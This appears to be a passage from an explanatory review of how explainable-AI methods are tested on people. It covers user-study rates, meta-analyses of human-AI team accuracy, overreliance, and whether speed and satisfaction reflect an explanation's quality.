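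An experiment can't supply the threshold that makes a result acceptable. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish this threshold from the measure itself and hold that it comes from policy. In their example, a carpal tunnel surgeon who succeeds less than 90% of the time might be in trouble, while people would consider a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate a miracle worker.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

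Most papers that propose explanation methods don't test them on people. In the most recent count, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. The count also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

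Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four had run user studies, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 used terms that suggested tests with people, and confirmed that 128 (0.7% of the total) included such tests. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", a common name for this kind of research. The search would also have missed papers that mentioned their experiments only in the main text.

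The tests Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one with logical flaws or grammatical errors.

Studies that measure reliance have different weaknesses. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of how appropriately people relied on AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, and about five measured whether people were more accurate with the AI's advice than without it.

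The studies also differed in what they counted. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts any accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance. Another ten used measures based only on cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. In the worked example, the traditional view includes the 7 cases where the officer and the AI made the same mistake, and the newer measures leave them out. The other two studies looked at whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

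Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers agree on definitions and standard measures, give underreliance as much attention as overreliance, and test people with relevant expertise on realistic tasks. They also recommend following people over repeated use, since reliance may change with experience, and checking whether users lose their own skills. Lee also recommends measuring behavior over time, using records of when people accept, override or change a decision, because trust ratings often predict reliance poorly.

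Generative AI will need further measures, since its tasks often have no single correct answer. A loan officer can only accept or reject a recommendation, but someone who asks a chatbot for a report might keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and delete the rest.

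## Do explanations reduce people's errors?

Explanations have reduced people's errors in some experiments but not in others. The clearest reduction came when the AI was far more accurate than its users. Participants who saw explanations accepted more of its advice, and most of that advice was right. Explanations have also led people to accept wrong advice. When people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations prevented about as many errors as they caused.

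### The average across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. It covers 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These experiments produced 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a single comparison, so an experiment that tests three kinds of explanation on two measures of performance can contribute six.

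The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an AI raises their average from 65% to 70%, then *g* is about 0.5.

On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), so there was no complementary performance. The AI's explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and the relative skill of the person and the AI.

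People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

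Their finding on explanations doesn't show that explanations have no effect. It comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied far more than chance would explain. If explanations helped in some settings and hurt in others, the average could look the same as if they had no effect.

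Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a second meta-analysis in October 2026, limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

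This time, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, the experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems. The researchers also report the advantage only compared with people working alone. An explanation would produce the same result if it only persuaded people to accept more advice from an AI that was better at the task than they were.

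Controlled experiments can isolate the explanation's own effect.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the fake ones. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

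| What participants saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap is a feature attribution that shades the most heavily weighted words darkest. Adding it to the verdict reduced errors from 38.1% to 27.5% of answers. This is a large improvement, but one sentence about the AI's accuracy reduced errors at least as much. The AI alone would have been wrong in only 13% of cases.

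The heatmap helped only slightly when participants did not see the verdict. Even that improvement may have come from the three practice reviews. One participant noticed that the fake practice review used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for the same pattern in the other reviews.

Lai and Tan also measured how often people followed the AI's verdict. People followed it 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 73.4% of the time with a heatmap that highlighted random words, which was still significantly more often than with the verdict alone. The choice of highlighted words therefore accounts for only part of the heatmap's influence.

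We can use these figures to check whether the heatmap helped people recognise the AI's mistakes. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the verdicts at random would be right whenever they accepted a correct verdict or rejected a wrong one:

0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2%

Participants scored 72.5%, only slightly more. Their accuracy and how often they followed the AI imply that they accepted about 79% of its correct verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant. The heatmap reduced errors mainly because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was much better at the task than they were.

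### When people are as accurate as the AI

Bansal and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,626 online workers, using tasks on which copying the AI would not be enough. In two experiments, participants decided whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 four-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

The researchers picked reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, close to the 87% and 85% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people had scored 67%. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

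Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, such as "62.7%". Some participants also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- The first supported only the AI's answer. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words to highlight.
- The second also gave the case for the next most likely answer.
- The third, called an adaptive explanation, gave the case for the other answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

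In one version for the reviews, a researcher, rather than LIME, chose which phrases to highlight. For the LSAT questions, all the explanations were short arguments that a researcher wrote or condensed from a test preparation book.

The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. On all three tasks, people and the AI together achieved complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate than either alone. When people also saw highlights for the AI's answer, their accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and the human-chosen highlights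 were not significantly better than LIME's.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews, so a 1-point gain in accuracy on those reviews would offset a 5.25-point loss on the rest.

More generally, suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by *a* points and of wrong answers by *b* points, then:

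change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the explanation reduces errors whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Lai and Tan's heatmap may have been close to this case, since people who saw it accepted right and wrong verdicts at similar rates. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people could already recognise many of the AI's mistakes, so accepting its advice more often risked adding more errors.

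The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. The reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for most people, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT arguments show how an explanation can mislead. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants therefore couldn't tell from an argument's style whether the answer was right. They had to find the flaw in the reasoning, which was the skill the questions tested.

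The adaptive explanations were meant to solve this problem. They made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who rejects the AI's wrong answer to a question with four options still has to find the right one among the other three.

### Why an explanation can fail to expose a mistake

One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and may then trust its recommendation more without examining the reasons given. Lai and Tan's random heatmap supports this, since the highlighted words could not have helped anyone judge whether a verdict was right. In another condition, people followed the AI more often when told that it was about 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance. The effect nearly disappeared when they were also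 told that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10. A loan officer could similarly be reassured just because a refusal comes with an attribution.

People may also ignore an explanation because using it to check the AI's answer takes too much effort, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues. Suppose a loan officer receives $1 for each correct decision, the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and checking its explanation would let the officer correct half of those mistakes. Checking then earns the officer an average of 10 cents per case. If checking takes three minutes and the officer values their time at $15 an hour, it costs 75 cents, so it makes sense to accept the recommendation without checking. If it takes 15 seconds, it costs about 6 cents and is worth doing. On this account, an explanation can reduce overreliance by making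 mistakes quicker to find.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. If the bank's system reports that an applicant missed two payments and links to the entries, a loan officer can check them in seconds. But the officer can't check whether the applicant will repay, and no attribution or counterfactual would change that. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow this kind of verification, which would explain why explanations so rarely produce complementary performance.

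The hotel review results are a counterexample to Fok and Weld's argument if "useful" means reducing errors. People made far fewer mistakes with the heatmap, even though it didn't let them verify a verdict. The argument is more convincing as an account of complementary performance. To do better than the AI, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones, which requires some way to tell them apart.

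People might also learn to tell them apart from experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) checked which experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis's 74 papers told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Pair compared with the better of person and AI (*g*) | 95% interval |
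|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback was not clearly related to the result. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. For example, over the course of 50 cases, a loan officer might learn that the AI is usually wrong when its explanation cites an old missed payment.

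This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate with feedback is compatible with no benefit, and none of the researchers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants received feedback after every answer, and those given explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, which fits the pattern. But participants who saw only the AI's confidence did equally well.

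Feedback is also hard to provide in many real decisions, since a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

### Reasoning as text or as a graph

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so their explanations might be especially persuasive when they are wrong. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice more mistakes if they saw a model's reasoning as a graph. Each box in the graph holds a premise or a conclusion, and lines show which statements support or oppose others. The comparison group saw the same reasoning as text with headings and bullet points.

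Each of the 204 participants attempted 15 puzzles. Some got verbal puzzles, such as working out from a list of someone's activities when they could have gone to the park. The others got visual puzzles, in which they chose the picture that completed a pattern. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. For 5 of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

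The graphs had opposite effects on the two kinds of puzzle. The table shows the significant differences between graph and text, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 14 lower with the graph | No significant difference |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was right | No significant difference | 19 higher with the graph |
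| Gave the right answer when the model was wrong | 13 higher with the graph | 23 lower with the graph |

For verbal puzzles, the graph helped only on the hard questions, where it reduced overreliance by 20 points. For visual puzzles, it did harm on both easy and hard questions.

Fok and Weld's argument could account for this contrast. In a verbal puzzle, each box in the graph is a step that the reader can compare with the text of the question. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to match abstract statements about shapes and positions with the picture while also following the graph. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, and participants asked for highlights on the pictures. The model's mistakes also differed. Before the experiment, the researchers examined its reasoning for wrong answers and found that false or invented evidence was especially common in the visual puzzles, whereas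 in the verbal puzzles the model more often drew the wrong conclusion from valid evidence. A graph that sets out each inference is better suited to exposing wrong conclusions than false evidence.

With the graph, overreliance fell more among people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, but underreliance also rose more. Some of the apparent improvement in judgement may therefore be greater general scepticism.

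Every participant saw the model's reasoning in one form or the other, so the experiment shows which display worked better for each kind of puzzle, but not whether either was better than showing the model's answer alone.

### Training explanations on human decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. Developers usually train these models to give correct answers or to write responses that people like. The main task was to decide whether a short social media post came from a person or an AI. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT, and a language model wrote an AI version of each post from a summary of it.

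The explanations did not state a verdict. They listed two to six things to look for in the post, such as a type of phrase. The training had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read posts with explanations by ordinary language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time.
2. They trained a simulator to predict, for any post and explanation, how likely a person was to answer "human" or "AI".
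3. They had a language model, Qwen 3.6, write many explanations and rewarded it for those that the simulator expected to produce correct decisions.

The main part of the reward was:

reward = log(predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

The logarithm gives the model the most credit for improving its worst explanations. Raising the predicted probability from 20% to 40% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 60% to 80% adds only 0.29. The model also lost some reward for long explanations and for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

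Given two explanations of the same post, the simulator was 64.1% accurate, with half credit for ties, at identifying the one that had led to more correct decisions. It made many errors but was still accurate enough to be useful in training.

Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to see the posts alone or with one of six kinds of explanation. Those who saw the posts alone were right 50.2% of the time. Explanations from the untrained model raised this to 51.2%, while those from the model trained on human decisions raised it to 63.8%. The improvement was largest for AI-written posts, which people identified correctly 45.4% of the time without explanations and 60.8% with the trained model's explanations.

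The other training methods helped much less. One version learned from explanations that people said they preferred, and another learned to classify the posts correctly itself. A third learned from the simulated decisions of a language model instead of real people. This was the best of the alternatives, but people who read its explanations were right only 55.2% of the time. Language models are poor substitutes for people here because they are much better at the task. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when it played the part of a participant.

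The method also worked on a second task, in which participants read speeches from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They were right 50.7% of the time with the speech alone and 61.7% with explanations from the trained model. With explanations from an untrained model that had seen examples of helpful and unhelpful explanations, they were right 51.2% of the time.

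The researchers assigned the explanations at random and found large effects on two tasks, which is strong evidence that an explanation's wording can change how many errors people make. It is less clear that the explanations taught people to judge the posts for themselves. Shu and colleagues give the example of an AI-written post that describes feeling "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation could call this phrase a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or informal emotional language, which suggests a person. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained explanations pointed to signs of AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% for every other method.

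The trained explanations may therefore have worked partly by hinting at the answer. The experiment can't show how much, because no group saw only the model's verdict. Given how well Qwen did as a participant, such a group might have made fewer errors than people who read the explanations. In Lai and Tan's study, participants gained far more from the verdict alone than from the heatmap alone.

### Warnings about an AI's bias

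An explanation can also describe a weakness of the AI rather than its reasons for a recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested charts that showed how strongly an AI favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. In the study, 48 people without legal expertise granted or denied parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers altered the data so that criminal history and reoffending were unrelated to race or sex. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who had not.

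Every participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8% respectively. A rise was unlikely because the researchers simulated the AI so that half its recommendations were wrong, and generated the bias figures at random, so the charts couldn't help anyone work out which recommendations to reject.

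Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The average gap fell from 26.6 points without the AI to 11.1 with the charts, and the gap between men and women fell by a similar amount.

However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who judges four candidates from each group might get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The last column below gives the average gap for someone who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, whatever the candidate's race.

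| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not significantly affect their results. But the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not good evidence that the charts reduced bias.

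The researchers also found that decisions to deny parole were more often correct with the charts, with the average rising from 45.3% without the AI to 62.8%. This result may have the same flaw. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right about 60% of all candidates, more than half of their denials taken together must have been correct. The average could be as low as 45.3% only because each participant's percentage counts equally, however few candidates they turned down. A participant whose only denial was wrong would score 0%, and such extreme scores are much more likely in 8 decisions than in 32. Giving participants the same number of decisions in every condition would remove both problems.

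## Do faster work and satisfied users show that an explanation is good?

An explanation that leaves people's errors unchanged could still be worth having if it saved them time or made them happier to use the system. Time and satisfaction are also easier to measure than errors, because measuring them doesn't require a correct answer for each case. But people can work quickly by accepting whatever the AI recommends, and they can be satisfied with an explanation that has misled them.

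### Time spent and time saved

Explanations take time to read, and some kinds of complexity add more time than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this with if-then rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

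Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, meaning a named combination of conditions, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out these combinations instead of naming and defining them separately. A bank that defines an "affordability band" in its letter and then refers to it may therefore slow its readers down, even if this makes the letter shorter.

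None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response times instead. Under a tight deadline, the same complexity might have caused mistakes. The experiment measured only the effort of reading the rules, since nobody could answer the questions without them.

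An explanation can save users time when they have to find out what went wrong. In *XNLI*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied software that draws charts in response to typed requests. In one of their scenarios, an analyst asks about films with high earnings, but the software looks for films with "high" in the title. The XNLI system shows which data, filters and chart type the software inferred, and which words in the request led to them.

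Twelve participants tried to reproduce target charts, some with XNLI and some with a version that gave no explanations. They reproduced 96% of the charts with XNLI and 81% without it. Their average time was about 600 seconds without XNLI and 540 with it, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.20), so the study is much better evidence of fewer failures than of faster work. XNLI also had controls for correcting a chart and hints for rewording a request, which the other version lacked, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

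Participants spent time using the explanations for 125 of the 149 results that matched their expectations, often just to confirm the results. They also used them for 79 of the 95 unexpected results, to locate the problem. Without explanations, some people changed or deleted words in their request to see what would happen, and Feng and colleagues observed that this took considerable time. An explanation is therefore more likely to save time overall if the system often makes mistakes that are hard to trace.

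A person's speed relative to others says little about whether they understood an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, identifying an agent's goal from a moment in a game and an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

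Participants who took longer tended to be more accurate. The correlation between total time and accuracy was 0.325, so differences in time accounted for about 11% of the variation in accuracy. This relationship is weak, but with 100 participants it is unlikely to be due to chance. Slowing someone down might not help, though, because careful people may both take longer and answer more accurately.

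### When slower work is better

The bank may want its loan officers to work more slowly, at least when the AI is wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The bank could require officers to enter their own decision before seeing the AI's, or make them wait for the recommendation. In the experiment, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alongside the recommendation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A bank that judged these designs by speed and satisfaction would probably reject them.

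In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) recommend encouraging people to evaluate AI output thoroughly, and suspect that a confusing explanation can accidentally prompt them to do so. Their participants read a short passage, a question about it and an AI's answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. Some saw the passage with words highlighted by integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, while others saw it with words highlighted by people.

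Participants who saw the integrated gradients highlights took significantly longer and found them less helpful, yet they judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw the human highlights and 79% for those who saw none. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the less helpful highlights led people to examine the answers more closely. Because the differences in accuracy were not significant, the study is weak evidence that the confusing highlights improved judgement.

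It would help if researchers reported time separately for right and wrong recommendations, as they already can for errors. Pafla and colleagues' participants spent longer on the AI's wrong answers than on its right ones. That is a sensible way to divide time, but an overall average would not show it.

People may take less time with an explanation because they understood the recommendation sooner or because they checked it less. A shorter time is therefore a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if people make equally good decisions with both.

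### Ratings and proxy tasks compared with the real task

Researchers often ask people how much they trust or like an explanation, or test whether people can use it to predict the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman examined whether these easier measures predict how well people make decisions with an AI.

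Results from a proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's decision, did not predict the results when people made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Ratings of trust and preference also failed to predict performance, even when people gave them right after doing the real task.

The loan example shows how a proxy task can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose the bank's AI is right about 80 of 100 applications, and the bank tests two explanations:

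- The first states the AI's formula. Officers can then predict all 100 of its recommendations, but they have no reason to doubt any of them, so they accept them all and make 80 correct decisions.
- The second links each missed payment to the bank's records. Officers can predict only 60 recommendations from it, but they discover that 10 of the 20 wrong ones rest on clerical errors. If they reject those and accept the rest, they make 90 correct decisions.

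The first explanation wins on the proxy task by 40 points and loses on the real task by 10.

Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion applies to explanations meant to improve joint decisions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) test understanding instead, because their explanations are supposed to teach people to do a task alone. For that purpose, a test of understanding is much closer to the real task. Towers and colleagues' question about an agent's goal is similarly close to what a developer needs to know when debugging the agent.

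### Explanations with no useful content

If people were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, researchers could not use a satisfaction questionnaire to tell them apart. The idea of a placebic, or empty, explanation comes from the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments comparing placebic explanations of an AI's advice with what they call actionable ones, which contain information people can reuse.

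| Experiment | Placebic explanation | Actionable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | This move is the most advantageous. | This move attacks the king and a rook at once with your pawn. |
| Retirement benefits | Filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. | This person will live a long time, so filing later is worthwhile because it raises the monthly payment. |

The chess experiment is the subject of Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and after a wrong move the software recommended the right one. One group received only the recommendation, while the others also received a placebic or an actionable explanation. Everyone then attempted up to five puzzles without help, and the researchers scored each attempt as follows:

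score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The average test score was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebic explanations and 0.110 after no explanation. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any groups.

This score combines mistakes with time, so it cannot show which of them improved. Someone who solves a puzzle in 2 moves and 50 seconds gets the same score, 0.1, as someone who takes 4 moves and 25 seconds. The researchers also left out 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. A good explanation may have mattered most in those attempts.

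The retirement benefits experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* provides stronger evidence. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim Social Security to receive the largest total payout. They practised on ten cases, seeing the correct ages after each answer, and two of the three groups also saw explanations. The participants then did ten more cases without explanations.

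In the test, participants' choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after no explanations. The actionable group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group. It was not significantly more accurate than the group without explanations (*p* = 0.07), although it earned significantly larger bonuses, which depended on accuracy.

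The two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close, and it indicated that the groups differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.048). This is better evidence than the chess experiment's lack of a significant difference, which may only mean that 96 respondents were too few.

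The experiments had the same authors and a similar design but used different participants and separate data, so each adds evidence. Their agreement would be more convincing if another team had found the same thing.

The researchers also compared each person's ratings with that person's test errors:

| What participants rated | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | −0.39 |
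| How much the explanations helped them understand | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | −0.07 (not significant) |

The correlation of −0.39 means that more satisfied people tended to make smaller errors. It may not show that satisfaction measures the quality of an explanation, because participants gave their ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus after each answer. One of the statements they rated was that the practice section had prepared them well for the test. People who had just done well had reason to agree, whichever explanations they had seen.

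The ratings of how much the explanations helped correlated with performance but did not differ significantly between placebic and actionable explanations. They are therefore also hard to use for judging which explanation is better.

### When satisfied people do worse

In Pafla and colleagues' study, people who were more satisfied with the explanations tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.25), as did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). The negative correlations in the retirement study have the opposite meaning, because they were with error rather than performance.

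The reason may be that half the AI's answers were deliberately wrong, which participants did not know. They judged 95% of its correct answers correctly but only 52% of its wrong ones. Someone who trusted the AI completely would have scored 50%. With a more accurate AI, satisfied people might have scored higher than the others. Unlike the people in the retirement study, these participants also never learned how well they had done, so their results could not influence their ratings.

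Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, found a mismatch when they tested explanations of loan decisions. Each of 179 participants decided four applications with an AI's predictions, two of which were wrong, then decided them again after seeing an explanation. The explanations were LIME feature attributions, if-then rules or counterfactuals.

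Only counterfactuals significantly improved people's decisions, by an average of 0.31 correct answers out of 4. But they received the lowest satisfaction ratings, while the rules received the highest. If the bank had chosen by satisfaction, it would have picked the rules, which made no significant difference to performance. The study does not show that counterfactuals work better than the alternatives, however. Attributions also raised the average slightly, and the researchers did not test whether counterfactuals raised it significantly more. No group reconsidered its decisions without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

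Ratings of understanding can mislead too. Towers and colleagues asked participants how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal and how easy it made the goal to identify. Guessing would have given the correct answer 25% of the time.

| Explanation of the agent's behaviour | Correct answers | Understanding (out of 5) | Ease (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
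| A forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| A heatmap of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People gave the video the highest ratings, and it also led to the most accurate answers, but their ratings of the other explanations did not reliably match accuracy. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were not much better than guesses. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. Confidence was no more reliable than ratings as a sign of accuracy. When people felt very confident after reading a description of the next action, they were right only 21% of the time.

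Two studies by Sovrano and Vitali had different results. In the study of IBM's credit approval system, people answered more questions correctly with the interactive version, but they seemed less satisfied with it and took a median of about two minutes longer. The differences in satisfaction and time were not significant, but people did find the interactive version significantly more cumbersome. Sovrano and Vitali suggest that learning takes effort, and that people who are paid to complete a study prefer whatever lets them finish sooner. Lage and colleagues have the same concern about their own results, in which people preferred explanations that were quicker to use.

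Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, then recruited 68 university students to test explanations of the credit system and of a program that predicts heart disease. Some students used interactive tools, one of which let them ask their own questions. This time, effectiveness and satisfaction rose together.

The two results may not conflict, since the fall in satisfaction in the first study could have been due to chance. The studies also compared the interactive tool with different alternatives. In the first study, people without the tool had a short web page and could search the web. In the second, they had a document that would have filled more than 50 printed pages for each system. People could easily find an interactive tool more tiresome than a short page but less tiresome than a document that long, so its satisfaction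 score depends heavily on what the researchers compare it with.

### When satisfaction matters in itself

The best reason to measure satisfaction is that an explanation can't help people who refuse to read it. A design that reduces errors in a one-hour experiment may not reduce them at a bank if loan officers switch it off in the first week. All 12 participants in the XNLI study agreed that they would use the system again, 11 of them strongly. This doesn't show that they would keep using it, but people would probably soon abandon a tool that most of its testers didn't want to use again.

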